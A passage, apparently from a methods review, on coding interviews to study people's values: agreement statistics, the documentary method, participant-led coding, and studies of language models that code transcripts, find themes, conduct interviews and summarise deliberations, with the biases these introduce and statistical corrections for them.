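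A high kappa shows that the coders applied the labels consistently, but not that they were right. Both might have mistaken "very thorough" for praise. McDonald and colleagues add that people can agree on a code and still interpret its meaning differently. One coder may think "controlling the pace of bad news" describes a patient's right, while the other thinks it describes a way of coping with fear. They would label the same passages but give a policy writer different advice. Kappa also covers only the codes the coders were asked to apply. If patients kept mentioning who else was in the room and the codebook had no code for this, two coders could miss it every time and still score 1.

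The statistic is more informative when the task is narrow. McDonald and colleagues used it to check whether two of them were selecting papers for their survey consistently. On 70 papers, kappa was 0.849, and the coders disagreed about seven, mainly over whether qualitative methods played a secondary role or none. They resolved those seven by discussion and divided the remaining papers between them.

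### What a code leaves out

A code usually records what a passage is about but not the question that prompted it. Crabtree's interviewers asked people how they felt about having smart technology and AI in their homes. They meant future technology, but two participants answered by describing how they already lived with devices they owned. An analyst who filed these answers under the question would report them as opinions about a future product. A patient who says "yes" when an interviewer asks whether she was upset gives weaker evidence than one who mentions being upset unprompted, but both may receive the code "distress".

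Codes also lose the order of events. A patient might call her doctor "fine" and mention twenty minutes later that she changed hospitals. The codes "satisfied" and "changed hospitals" don't show that the second remark casts doubt on the first. Some researchers combine thematic analysis with narrative analysis to preserve the order.

Coding can easily lose irony, because a sarcastic compliment contains the same words as a sincere one. It can also easily lose intensity, because a single code can cover both a passing complaint and one that makes the speaker cry. One of Crabtree's participants sighed before saying that the question was difficult and that they tried to forget about the devices. A code such as "accepts data collection" might fit the words but would not record the sigh.

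A code that records only what people want groups together those who want the same thing for different reasons. For example, the code "wants a delay" would cover two patients who each want a day before they hear survival figures, one so that her husband can be there and the other because she knows she will stop listening after the first shock. A chatbot could help the first by suggesting that she wait for him, and the second by giving her the information in small pieces.

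Analysts can code a silence only if the transcript records it. A long pause before "yes, he was kind" may be lost when someone types up the recording, and a subject that every participant avoids never appears. Conversation analysts use a special notation for details such as pauses. Crabtree chose not to use it and relied on corrected automatic transcripts, which he considered adequate for following people's reasoning.

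An analyst can recover much of the detail that a code leaves out if the code stays linked to its passage. In interpretative phenomenological analysis, a method for studying how people understand their own experiences, researchers list each theme with a short extract and a line number, so anyone who doubts the theme can look up the passage. A developer who receives only a list of themes can't do this. Analysts can also add codes for tone or motive, but each new code adds a judgement that coders may disagree on.

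### The documentary method and its objection to abstraction

Crabtree thinks the trouble lies in how analysts create their categories, as well as in what the labels omit. He finds the same general procedure in content analysis, grounded theory, interpretative phenomenological analysis and thematic analysis. The analyst moves beyond what people said to more abstract concepts which, by some of these methods' own accounts, are not in the data. Crabtree would rather describe the reasoning that participants themselves expressed.

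His alternative comes from Harold Garfinkel, the founder of ethnomethodology, which studies the methods people use to make sense of everyday life. Garfinkel described a "documentary method of interpretation", in which a person treats one remark as evidence of an underlying pattern, then uses the pattern to understand the next remark. People do this in ordinary conversation. Crabtree does it across a set of transcripts:

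1. He copies extracts into a document, under headings taken from the interview questions. He keeps each question with its answer so that the talk retains the sense it had for the participants.
2. He looks for remarks that any competent speaker would hear as being about the same thing, even if they answered different questions.
3. He groups these remarks and gives the group a label that describes them.

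In the television study, participants sat in a caravan while an AI system used smart-home devices to adapt a programme to them. Participants talked about already living with such technology when answering questions about the caravan, their homes and control. Crabtree grouped these remarks under the topic "the future is already here".

Defenders of abstraction reply that the meaning of talk isn't obvious. Kathryn Roulston, whom Crabtree quotes, compares an interviewee's words to a dirty window. Braun and Clarke argue that every analyst brings theoretical assumptions, so it is better to state them than claim to have none. Crabtree answers that people who share a language understand most of what they say to one another, and that theorising is optional. He also argues that the established methods already rely on Garfinkel's, because researchers who use them have to decide whether a remark is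 evidence of a category.

This is a good reason to doubt that analysts always need theory to understand an ordinary remark. It is less clear that Crabtree avoids abstraction when he chooses a label. He insists that his label only describes the extracts, but he also says he could have called the topic something else. One participant was not very worried about being tracked. Another said that people still cared but could do nothing about it. Crabtree's label, "The future is already here", covers both views, and a policy writer who saw only the label might take it as consent. Crabtree says that tracing remarks back to individuals would lose the wider social reasoning, but a developer deciding what data a product may collect needs to know which people did not mind being tracked and which felt they could not stop it.

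Crabtree accepts that a shared language may not be enough to follow specialists such as air traffic controllers. For ordinary talk, he thinks anyone should be able to check an analysis by reading the extracts, and he links to his transcripts so that readers can try the method. Someone who believes that all interpretation involves theory could still adopt this test and follow his advice to keep questions with their answers.

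### Participants who code their own chats

Another way to limit an analyst's influence is to give the coding to the people whose values are at issue. In *CALMA*, Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tried this with a chatbot meant to teach history to high-school students. They wanted to find the dimensions, or axes, on which people judge a model's answers, without starting from a researcher's list such as "helpfulness" and "harmlessness". There were two groups, one of 11 MIT students, all US citizens, and one of 15 professionals from India. Participants talked to the chatbot, labelled its answers in their own chats and in a small shared set, and grouped their labels. Some then met to agree on a final list.

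All the MIT participants coded the same answer about Thanksgiving. It described the holiday's food and traced the holiday to a meal that the Pilgrims and the Wampanoag shared in 1621. The participants' labels included "factual", "dry", "incomplete", "American viewpoint" and "racially biased". These labels don't necessarily conflict, because an answer can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out what happened to the Wampanoag afterwards. Keeping only the most common label would have hidden this possibility.

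Both groups also used the word "bias". Soni and colleagues report that the Indian group was mainly concerned with religious and colonial bias, and the MIT group with racial and cultural framing. The groups differed in emphasis, since MIT participants also wrote "colonial bias" and "religious bias". Some of them sorted their labels into "helpful bias" and "unhelpful bias", so a developer who penalised the model for every answer labelled "bias" would misrepresent their views.

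The word "bias" does not appear as an axis on either group's final list. The MIT group had an axis called "cultural context", which covered how events affected different groups and whether the chatbot distinguished minority from majority perspectives. The Indian group had "inclusive", which asked for different schools of thought, such as those of the coloniser and the colonised. These definitions give a grader much more guidance than "bias" does. But a label is easily separated from its definition, and one of the paper's tables gives the Indian group's "schools of thought" definition under the heading "cultural context".

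The researchers influenced the participants' labels. Early labels such as "summary" and "introduction" described the parts of an answer, so the researchers changed the training until participants wrote about values. The researchers also arranged the labels on a board by similarity of meaning before the discussion. Six people took part in the MIT discussion and twelve in the Indian one, which was online and lost time to technical problems, so some differences between the lists may be due to how the meetings were held. Soni and colleagues say that neither group was representative. They didn't compare the participants' codes with a researcher's codes for the same chats, or train a model on the results, so the pilot can't show how much bias the process removed or whether it would produce a better history tutor.

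Soni and colleagues distinguish choosing an axis from choosing a position on it. A group can agree that geographical breadth matters without agreeing on how much of it an answer should have. One participant said that a US high-school student who asks about the first president should be told George Washington, but that an answer about who invented printing should also include developments outside the West. Another found it hard to discuss the axes without taking sides, because people became aware of a value through where they stood on it. A grader can use an axis to decide what to look for in an answer, but also needs to know which position should score higher for a given question.

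## Language models that apply a codebook to interviews

Coding by hand is slow even when the passages are short. For *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026), two experienced coders each spent about seven and a half hours on 150 answers, most of them under 100 words. A developer with thousands of full interviews would have to pay for months of this work, so many researchers now give the codebook to a language model and have it label the passages.

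### How the procedure works

The researcher writes a prompt much like the instructions she would give a human assistant, with a codebook entry and often a few passages she has already coded. She adds a new passage, ideally with the interviewer's question that prompted it, and asks for a short reason followed by a label. Given the entry for "controlling the pace of bad news" and the remark about the survival chart, the model might reply that the speaker objects to seeing figures before she was ready, so the code applies. A program repeats this for every passage. The model can label the same passage differently on different runs, so some researchers run each passage several times and keep the most common label.

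She then compares the model's labels with human coders' labels on a sample of passages. If she used those passages to improve the prompt, the agreement will look better than it is. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) used the same five transcripts to choose and evaluate its prompts, so it calls its agreement figures developmental.

The test passages should also be things that people actually said. In *An Application of Large Language Models to Coding Negotiation Transcripts*, Friedman, Cho and colleagues (2024) started with 770 sentences that an expert had written or approved as clear examples of 19 codes, such as "rejecting offer". With definitions and sample sentences in its prompt, Claude 2 coded 96% of the test sentences correctly. Its agreement with human coders was lower on four complete negotiations. Friedman and colleagues had removed the code for lying,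 because a model can't determine what is true from the transcript alone.

The reasons a model gives for its labels help the researcher find mistakes. If it labels a passage "satisfied" because the patient called her doctor "very thorough", the researcher can see that it missed the sarcasm. But *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* warns that these reasons may not reflect how the model arrived at a label. In that study, asking for step-by-step reasoning before refining the prompt sometimes lowered agreement.

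The codebook's wording can matter a great deal. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), six models coded chats between people and AI systems. They agreed with the author's labels at a kappa of 0.84 to 0.91 when the prompt included the codebook, and 0.68 to 0.81 when it instead included a set of rules written before the codebook. Because one person supplied the labels, these figures measure how well the models reproduced that person's reading of the chats. In the same study, three other models predicted which of 17 codes two readers would apply most consistently. Their pooled ranking had a correlation of only 0.28 with human coders' actual agreement, which could easily be due to chance. Researchers therefore still need people to try out a codebook to find its ambiguous entries.

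### Short answers about unmet needs

Marston and colleagues wanted to know whether models could help aid agencies code what refugees say they need. They thought it wrong to reuse or collect refugees' interviews just to test software, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write 150 answers instead. For each answer, they specified the needs to mention, a style of speaking and how much of the answer should be relevant. The codebook had nine categories: seven kinds of need, "other" and "unrelated response". Two people independently chose each answer's main category, and a lead researcher settled the 5.3% on which they disagreed.

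The researchers then tested 46 configurations of 20 models, running each answer seven times. Thirty-two configurations reached a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.80 against the human codes, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 0.922. Some models did much better in a reasoning mode, in which they generate intermediate text before answering; Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0.651 to 0.838. Marston and colleagues say that reasoning consistently added 10 to 15 points to their overall score out of 100, but their results show gains of about 2 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 also scored lower at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest.

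They examined the best configuration of each of the 14 models that had reached 0.80, and found that the remaining errors were concentrated in certain kinds of answer:

- **Physical safety.** The text of the paper says this category caused disproportionate errors in 13 of the 14 models, and its results table lists it for all 14. A person who fears violence may describe what happened at night without ever mentioning safety.
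- **Discrimination.** Six models recognised it in fewer than 80% of the relevant answers. They tended to choose the service that the speaker couldn't get, so someone turned away from a clinic because of her ethnicity might be counted as needing medical treatment.
- **Needs outside the list.** No model was strong at using "other", which would have required more than 91% correct. Nine scored between 80% and 91%, and five scored lower. An agency that relies on them would learn less about needs it hadn't anticipated.

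Some models also coded answers as "education" because they mentioned children, even when the speaker said nothing about learning.

The overall score does not show these differences. It gives full credit for the main need, half credit for another need that the speaker presented as important, and 0.15 for a topic mentioned in passing. GPT-oss-120b scored 93.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 92.9, so an agency comparing only their overall scores would not see that GPT-oss-120b was weak at recognising discrimination and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was strong.

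Marston and colleagues recommend spot checks for food and medical treatment, and systematic human review for categories such as safety and discrimination. The human review helps only if reviewers also read answers outside those categories, because a safety concern that the model has coded as "food" won't be among the answers coded as "physical safety".

The results are promising for short answers with one main topic, but they come from artificial English text written by one of the tested models. The study has not been peer reviewed, and several of its authors work for the company behind KoboToolbox, a data-collection platform that offers AI-assisted coding. Its estimate of a 94% time saving compares the human coders' 7.5 hours with 25 minutes of clicking, and leaves out the time spent checking the codes.

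### Long descriptions of rituals

Models did much worse at coding ethnographic texts. In *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) describe the task as extracting thin descriptions from thick ones. They used 567 excerpts about rituals in 73 cultures, with a median length of 653 words. One expert had coded nearly all of the 115 features, such as whether people danced and how emotionally aroused they were. Seven models received the feature definitions and chose from fixed options.

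The main measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. Precision is the share of a model's positive labels that are right, and recall is the share of real instances that it finds. The best average across the 115 features was 0.41. The strongest models scored above 0.60 on features that a text usually states outright, such as dancing or whether the ritual was a funeral. Scores were below 0.30 for psychological discomfort and level of arousal, which a reader has to infer.

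Two people independently coded each excerpt for six further features, all about people doing something in unison. The coders' kappa was 0.92 for singing and 0.25 for miscellaneous movement, and models generally did better on the features that coders agreed on more. Goodall and colleagues conclude that human agreement sets an approximate ceiling on model performance. The ceiling is only approximate because there were just six features and the comparison uses kappa for people but F1 for models. The models also agreed with one another less than the coders did (average kappa 0.23 versus 0.57), so combining several models' votes may not help much.

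Human coders tended to miss behaviour, while most models tended to report behaviour that wasn't there. Models made this error more often on longer excerpts. Their odds of correctly rejecting an absent feature fell by 42% for each standard deviation increase in log length.

These results are compatible with the humanitarian benchmark, because finding the main need in an 80-word answer is easier than checking a 650-word text for 115 features. Goodall and colleagues also gave the models no worked examples and told them to return only a number. They acknowledge that a fuller codebook might have helped. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports high agreement for schemes with very few categories and widely varying results for codebooks with 10 to 30 codes.

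A real interview is closer in length to the ritual texts. A researcher can cut it into short passages, but then the model may code "he was fine" without seeing that the patient later changed hospitals.

Scores also varied slightly by region, with F1 about 0.04 lower for texts from Oceania. A model that is less accurate for some groups than for others can mislead a researcher who compares them, even if its average accuracy is good.

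### Errors that depend on who is speaking

Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, looked for this problem in 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about hopes for their eldest child. Sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews with a codebook that separated ambitions, such as the child becoming a doctor, from aspirations, such as the child living with dignity. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and two versions of Llama 2 coded machine translations of the answers. Each prompt included four examples with reasons. The prompt for "religious aspirations" limited the code to hopes for the future, so a parent saying that the child already attended a religious school didn't count.

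ChatGPT's labels were right 91% of the time, but this overstates its performance because most codes were absent from most answers. Its average F1 was 0.414, compared with 0.542 for a much simpler classifier that Ashwin and colleagues trained on the sociologists' codes. The language models also applied most codes too often, some more than others. Secular aspirations were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones in the sociologists' coding, but about 3 times as common in ChatGPT's.

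Ashwin and colleagues then tested whether the errors were related to the speaker's characteristics, including refugee status, education, sex, income and experience of trauma. They found strong evidence that the language models' errors were related to these characteristics for many of the 19 codes, compared with one code for the simpler classifier. In the sociologists' coding, refugees were more likely than hosts to express low educational ambitions for their children. ChatGPT's coding gave the opposite result, though that difference was not statistically significant.

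These models are now old. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025) kept the same title and the same conclusion about bias in the peer-reviewed version, but softened their advice. Training a small model on human codes went from "probably preferable" in the 2023 abstract to "may be preferable" in the 2025 abstract.

More recent models agree more closely with human coders. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 with codebooks from earlier studies. In one case, the models' agreement with the original human coders was about 0.44, and those coders' agreement with one another was 0.45. By this measure the models were about as good as another human coder, but both figures are too low to suggest that the codes were reliable.

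Some over-counting may remain. *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (2026) applied three codes to 23 real interviews about research data. The model found discussion of ethics boards in 21 interviews, close to the original study's 22. But it counted 43 or 44 separate mentions, while the original study counted 33 across 30 interviews. The model may have produced false positives or split the same talk into smaller pieces.

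Even if agreement improves, errors may still depend on the speaker. Suppose a health service has 10,000 patient accounts from interviews in English and 10,000 from interviews through an interpreter. In each group, half the patients say they wanted to control the pace of bad news. A model never codes this wish in an account that doesn't mention it, but it detects 90% of the mentions in the English interviews and only 60% in the interpreted ones, perhaps because interpreted complaints are less direct. The model therefore reports the wish in 45% of the English accounts and 30% of the interpreted ones.

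The 15-point gap is entirely false. A policy writer who trusted it might decide that a chatbot doesn't need to ask patients in the second group how much they want to know. More interviews would only make the false gap look more certain. The usual check might not reveal the problem. Kappa between the model and a perfect human coder would be 0.90 for the English interviews and 0.60 for the interpreted ones, but a researcher who pooled the two sets would report 0.75.

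### Different models, different findings

A researcher who repeated the analysis with another model might find a different gap, or none. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such choices change a conclusion. They had 18 models produce 13 million labels for 37 coding tasks from published social science. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, once with human labels and once with a model's labels, and counted how often the results differed. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

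Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. This figure is the average of two error rates, one for hypotheses where the human labels showed a significant difference and one for hypotheses where they didn't. The models missed real differences more often than they reported false ones. Errors were most common when a result was close to the threshold for statistical significance, and even accurate models made them.

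Baumann and colleagues also tested how easily someone could get a wrong result on purpose by trying different models and rewording the prompt. At least one combination produced a statistically significant difference in 94.4% of cases where no real difference existed, and at least one reversed the direction of the difference in 68.3% of cases where a real one did. Prompt choice accounted for less than 1% of the variation in error that their statistical analysis explained. Rewording a prompt may make little difference on average, but a person with 18 models and at least five prompts can still pick the one combination that gives the answer they want. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their choice of model and prompt in advance and report every combination they try.

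The study covers material such as tweets, news articles and manifestos, not long interviews. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3, and a limit of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) left them almost no room to give reasons. The 31% figure may therefore be too high for current reasoning models. But it may be too low for interviews, because Baumann and colleagues removed passages on which human coders disagreed, and interviews contain many of those.

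### Correcting the percentage with a random sample

If a researcher knows how often the model is wrong in each group, she can correct its percentages. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced a method for this called design-based supervised learning. A simplified version for the health-service example has four steps:

1. The model codes all 20,000 accounts.
2. The researcher picks 100 accounts at random from each group, and people code them without seeing the model's labels.
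3. She counts the model's errors in each sample. Every account had a 1 in 100 chance of selection, so each error stands for about 100 errors in the whole group.
4. She adds the estimated number of missed mentions to the model's count, and would subtract any false positives.

| | Interviews in English | Interviews through an interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Mentions the model finds | 4,500 (45%) | 3,000 (30%) |
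| Missed mentions in the human-coded sample of 100 | 5 | 20 |
| Estimated missed mentions in the group | 500 | 2,000 |
| Corrected count | 5,000 (50%) | 5,000 (50%) |

The general formula gives each account a corrected value:

corrected value = prediction + (R / π) × (human label − prediction)

Here R is 1 if people coded the account and 0 if they didn't, and π is the account's chance of selection. An account that nobody coded keeps the model's label. If the model missed a mention in a sampled account, the corrected value is 0 + (1 / 0.01) × (1 − 0), or 100. If the model marked a mention that wasn't there, the corrected value is 1 + (1 / 0.01) × (0 − 1), or −99. These values make no sense for a single patient, but across a group they average out to the right percentage. In the full method, the prediction comes from a second model, which learns to predict the human label from the language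 model's label and other information about the document. Researchers can also use the corrected values in a regression.

Prediction-powered inference, a closely related approach, averages the model's labels and adds the average difference between human and model labels in the random sample. In the example, this again gives an estimate of 50% for both groups (45 + 5 and 30 + 20).

The correction needs no assumption about what kinds of mistakes the model makes, but the researcher must know each account's chance of being selected for human coding. If she picks accounts that look interesting, she can't tell how many others each one represents. The result also depends on chance, since a real sample might contain 3 or 8 misses where the table has 5. With 100 human-coded accounts from each group, the standard error of the corrected gap (how far it would typically be from the true gap) is about 4.5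 percentage points. Without the model's labels, the same 200 accounts would give a standard error of about 7 points, and people would have to code about 240 accounts per group to match the corrected estimate. The model's labels are therefore useful, though they were misleading on their own.

The method also treats the human labels as correct, so the coders' mistakes carry over into the corrected percentage. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses this by adding a stage. Coders label a random sample, and then some of those documents, again selected with known probabilities, go to adjudication. The researcher could send more of the documents on which coders disagreed. Other work tries to get more from the same labelling budget. *Surrogate-Powered Inference* (2025), for example, collects human labels in several waves, so that researchers can use early results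 to choose which documents people code next.

Baumann and colleagues tested design-based supervised learning and a similar method. Both brought false positives down to the expected rate, but they raised the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points. In the health-service example, a real gap of 5 points would usually go undetected, because the standard error is almost as large as the gap. Using about 100 human labels alone gave a false-positive rate of around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction.

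Correcting the percentages doesn't correct the labels on individual accounts. After the correction, the health service knows that about 2,000 mentions are missing from the interpreted interviews, but it has found only the 20 in its sample. If a policy writer searches the coded accounts for patients' reasons or for examples to put in a rule, only about 40% of the passages found will come from interpreted interviews, though the true share is half. Some kinds of complaint may be missing altogether. To find them, someone has to read interpreted accounts that the model left uncoded.

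## Language models that find themes and summarise deliberations

A codebook limits what a model can find, so researchers who don't yet know what matters in their interviews may ask a model to propose codes and themes itself.

### From transcripts to named themes

The usual procedure copies the stages of thematic analysis. Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, tried it on 15 interviews about the well-being of software engineers, each 40 to 75 minutes long. Their version goes roughly as follows:

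1. The model receives the research question, an interviewer's question and the answer. It returns codes, each with an exact quotation, a line reference and a short explanation.
2. A second prompt asks for themes that group the codes from one interview, with a name and a definition for each theme.
3. A third prompt merges the themes from all the interviews, splits any that cover too much, and ranks them by how often they occur, how much they explain and how varied their evidence is.
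4. People review the result and suggest themes to merge or rename. They can also rewrite the prompts and run the procedure again.

Early versions of the coding prompt returned passages that nobody had said, so the researchers asked for line references and checked the quotations against the transcripts. This check confirms that the speaker used those words, but not that they support the theme. A model could wrongly attach "Oh, he was very thorough" to a theme called "satisfaction with doctors", and the quotation would still pass. Later steps would probably miss the mistake, because the merging prompt receives the themes from each interview, not the full transcripts.

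### How the codes and themes compare with human work

Two researchers had already coded the interviews with software engineers by hand. Four experts compared the researchers' codes with the model's, without knowing which were which, and chose the model's in 58 of 95 comparisons, or 61%. Much of that lead comes from one expert, who chose the model's codes 20 times out of 23. The other three chose them 38 times out of 72, or 53%. Martinez Montes and colleagues suggest that the model's short, polished labels had an advantage beside the human codes, which were often longer and less uniform.

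In one of these comparisons, an engineer was asked how the company promotes diversity and answered, "They don't. If they do, it's invisible to me." One coder labelled this "Perception on diversity, equity and inclusion" and the other "Not perceiving DEI initiatives". The second label captures more of the answer, but neither records whether the engineer sounded resigned, angry or indifferent.

The experts also graded 24 sets of the model's codes from 1 to 4 on eight criteria. The highest average was 3.21, for explaining why a passage mattered, though the experts warned in their comments that a persuasive explanation could hide a weak code. The lowest was 2.59, for balancing a speaker's literal and underlying meaning, partly because the prompt had told the model to code literal meaning. Still, Goodall and colleagues found a similar weakness with ritual texts, where models did worst on features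 that a reader has to infer.

The final analysis had nine themes. This set was the best of five that the researchers generated with different combinations of models. Experts gave "The Team as a Protective Sanctuary" scores of 3 and 4 throughout. They gave a theme about supportive leadership only 1 each for its central idea and its boundaries, and thought it belonged inside another theme about companies that neglect their staff. The experts had no human-made themes for comparison. All five combinations used OpenAI's o3-mini for coding, so newer models may do better.

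### Training on human themes, or correcting the model as it works

Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on examples of human analysts' work, can bring its output closer to theirs. In *SFT-TA*, Yi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this on focus groups of 42 parents whose children have a rare coronary artery defect. Researchers had already found twelve themes in the discussions. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and combined it with other models that coded the transcripts, proposed themes and revised them over about three rounds. They then compared each human theme with the system's most similar theme. On a 0-to-1 measure of how closely the wording matched, GPT-4o alone scored 0.457 and the full system scored 0.560.

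The test partly measured memory, because the training examples included thirty paraphrases of each of ten human themes, and those ten were among the twelve the system had to match. The prompt also set the number of themes at exactly twelve. A fairer test would use interviews whose themes did not appear in the training data.

It is also unclear how much the fine-tuning helped. Yi and colleagues did not test their own system without a fine-tuned model, and adding a fine-tuned model to two earlier systems lowered this score (from 0.495 to 0.453, and from 0.497 to 0.483). Four raters who didn't know which system had produced the themes preferred the full system to GPT-4o alone, scoring it 4.28 out of 5 rather than 2.80 on whether someone could act on its themes. But the training would have helped with this too, because the model learned from useful human themes.

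An expert can also correct the model during the analysis. In *CentaurTA Studio* (Wang, Huang and Dragut, 2026), one model proposes codes, a second judges them, and a third drafts comments that a human reviewer might make. An expert edits the comments, and the system turns them into general instructions for later passages. For example, if an expert explained why "very thorough" was sarcastic, the system might tell the coding model to use the next sentence to interpret praise.

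They tested it on reflections that twelve Chinese students wrote about how they studied. Accuracy was 81% without feedback, 85% with the simulated reviewer alone and 90% with the expert's edits. An expert working without the simulated reviewer also reached 90%, but took 42 minutes instead of 25. When the researchers removed the step that turns comments into instructions, accuracy was 92%, but the work took three hours. That step therefore seems to save time more than it improves the codes.

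"Accuracy" here means the share of 18 rules that the codes satisfy, not the share of codes that are right. A judge model checks each code against the rules, seven of which concern format and language. A neatly worded code could meet most of the rules and still misread the student. Wang and colleagues compared the judge with one expert on 300 codes and found a kappa of 0.68. Agreement was lowest, at 0.64, on the rules specific to the study's subject, which need the most interpretation.

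### Interviews by a language model

Models can also conduct the interviews. Anthropic (2025) introduced a tool called Anthropic Interviewer in December and tested it on 1,250 professionals. Its model Claude drafts an interview plan, which researchers edit, and then interviews each person in writing for 10 to 15 minutes, adapting its questions to the answers. A researcher works with the tool to analyse the transcripts, and a separate AI tool identifies themes in them and counts how many people raised each one.

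In a survey after the interview, 97% said the conversation had captured their thoughts well. The participants came from crowdworking platforms, and Anthropic warns that they may have answered differently because they knew an AI was asking about AI. It also notes that a text interview misses tone of voice and facial expression.

Interviewees' accounts of how they use AI did not match Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. In the interviews, 65% said that AI mainly helped them do their work and 35% that it mainly did the work for them. In a separate sample of Claude conversations, the figures were 47% and 49% respectively. The samples differed, and people may rework an answer after the chat ends, so the gap doesn't show that participants were wrong. They may also have described how they would like to work, which would make their answers useful for studying values but misleading about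 behaviour.

Anthropic's much larger study, *What 81,000 people want from AI*, followed in March 2026. It reports 80,508 interviews in 70 languages, all from one week in December. The interviewer asked what people would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and then what that would make possible. Some people who first asked for automated emails turned out to want more time with their families, whereas a questionnaire that stopped at the first answer would have recorded a wish for efficiency.

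The classification then removed some of this detail. Claude put each person's hopes into a single main category, so someone who wanted both better work and more free time counted towards only one. "Professional excellence" came first with 18.8%, and "time freedom" had 11.1%. But 50% of people mentioned saving time as a benefit somewhere in the interview. When asked what could go wrong, 27% named unreliability, while 37% raised it at some point in the conversation. A developer using these figures to decide what to improve would need to know what each percentage measures.

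Interviews can also go badly even when the average rating is high. Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *InterviewPlayground*, ran 15 studies with five AI interviewers and 450 people, on weight management, Asian American identity and AI at work. They read the interviews that participants had rated worst and found that the most common failure was repeating a question. One participant complained that it was the sixth time they had been asked the same thing. The interviewer that collected the most relevant material asked about every topic in its guide, requested specific examples and signalled when it was moving on.

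People who disliked a sensitive question often didn't tell the interviewer, but reported the question through a button or left a note in the survey afterwards. A model that later searched the transcripts for themes would miss those notes, and might treat a short answer about discrimination as a sign that the subject mattered little to them. Ivey and colleagues also built simulated participants for testing interviewers cheaply. These predicted most measures of the human interviews well, but unlike many of the real participants, they told the interviewer when they were uncomfortable, so the interviewer moved on. A developer who tested only on them could miss the problem. Two of the researchers work for Listen Labs, which sells AI-led interviews.

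### Values inferred from casual chat

When asked what they care about, people may give the answer they would like to be true. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tried to avoid this by inferring values from ordinary conversation. Twenty people in their twenties chatted for about a month with "Day", a chatbot built on Claude that was told to behave like a friend but was not told to ask about values. The participants also completed a 57-item questionnaire that scores 19 values, such as tradition and self-direction (thinking and acting independently). A model then used each person's chats to map the topics they discussed and to fill in the same questionnaire on their behalf.

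Eighteen of the 20 participants agreed that the topic map was accurate, and 13 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values. But when participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 preferred the one based on their own questionnaire answers to the one based on the model's answers.

The model's inferences were based only on what people had chosen to talk about. One participant pointed out that if she kept talking about her job, it would base its description of her on her job. The model also tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. Someone may keep a religious fast every year and never mention it to a chatbot, whereas a questionnaire includes direct questions about tradition.

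In another test, a model answered questions as if it were the participant, who rated each answer from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). On questions that participants had written themselves, answers based on a month of their chats averaged 4.83, and answers based on their questionnaire scores averaged 4.62. An impersonal version averaged 3.70 and a version designed to be the participant's opposite averaged 2.27, so participants were evidently not accepting whatever they saw. The chats did only slightly better than the questionnaire, and with 20 participants the difference could be due to chance.

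Yun and colleagues stress that they measured whether people felt understood. People can accept a wrong profile because its explanation is well written, or reject an accurate one because it is unflattering. The researchers couldn't identify these cases because their only standard for a person's values was that person's own account. Seventeen participants worried about companies building such profiles. One said Day seemed like a person while it took notes in the background.

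The map is probably more useful to a developer than the scores, because a user can click on a topic and see the messages behind it. A high score for security doesn't show whether the person fears losing a job or being burgled.

### Summaries of group discussions

A summary of a policy deliberation has to represent people who disagree. Suppose 100 residents discuss whether a hospital should let a chatbot deliver test results. Eighty-eight are in favour because it would shorten the wait. Seven object because they want a person with them when they hear bad news, and five because they share a phone with relatives. A tool that ranks themes by frequency may put the objections last or leave them out. If it writes that "some residents raised concerns", it records the minority's position but omits their two reasons, each of which would need a different remedy from the hospital.

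An average rating wouldn't reveal the loss. If the 88 supporters rate the summary's fairness 6 out of 7 and the 12 objectors rate it 2, the average is still 5.5. In a better test, readers list every position in the transcript before the tool runs, including any that only one person held, along with the reasons people gave for each. They then check which reasons appear in the summary, and ask the people who gave them whether the summary represents them. Reporting the results separately for each position would show whether the summary had failed the objectors.

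For the parents' focus groups, such a check finds a theme that the system only partly covered, although raters who knew the discussions gave the full system 5 out of 5 for covering the parents' experiences. Yi and colleagues print a table that pairs each human theme with the system's closest one, and it matches "Freedom from hypervigilance related to the condition" with "Support from faith or community when needed". (The column headings appear to be reversed, because an appendix quotes one of the supposedly generated themes as a human original.) The system also produced a theme about worrying less when doctors explain the risks, which covers part of the idea of freedom from hypervigilance but leaves out parents who understand the risks and still can't stop watching their child.

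### Whether interpretive researchers should use these tools

Some qualitative researchers publicly rejected generative AI for reflexive analysis in 2025. They have a strong argument, because reflexive analysis asks analysts to be open about the position from which they interpret, as Ho was about having hired domestic workers. A model can generate a paragraph about its standpoint, but on this view it has no life experience for a reader to take into account. The objection rests on that requirement rather than on the quality of the codes, so better codes wouldn't answer it, and it doesn't apply to a team that uses a fixed codebook to count complaints.

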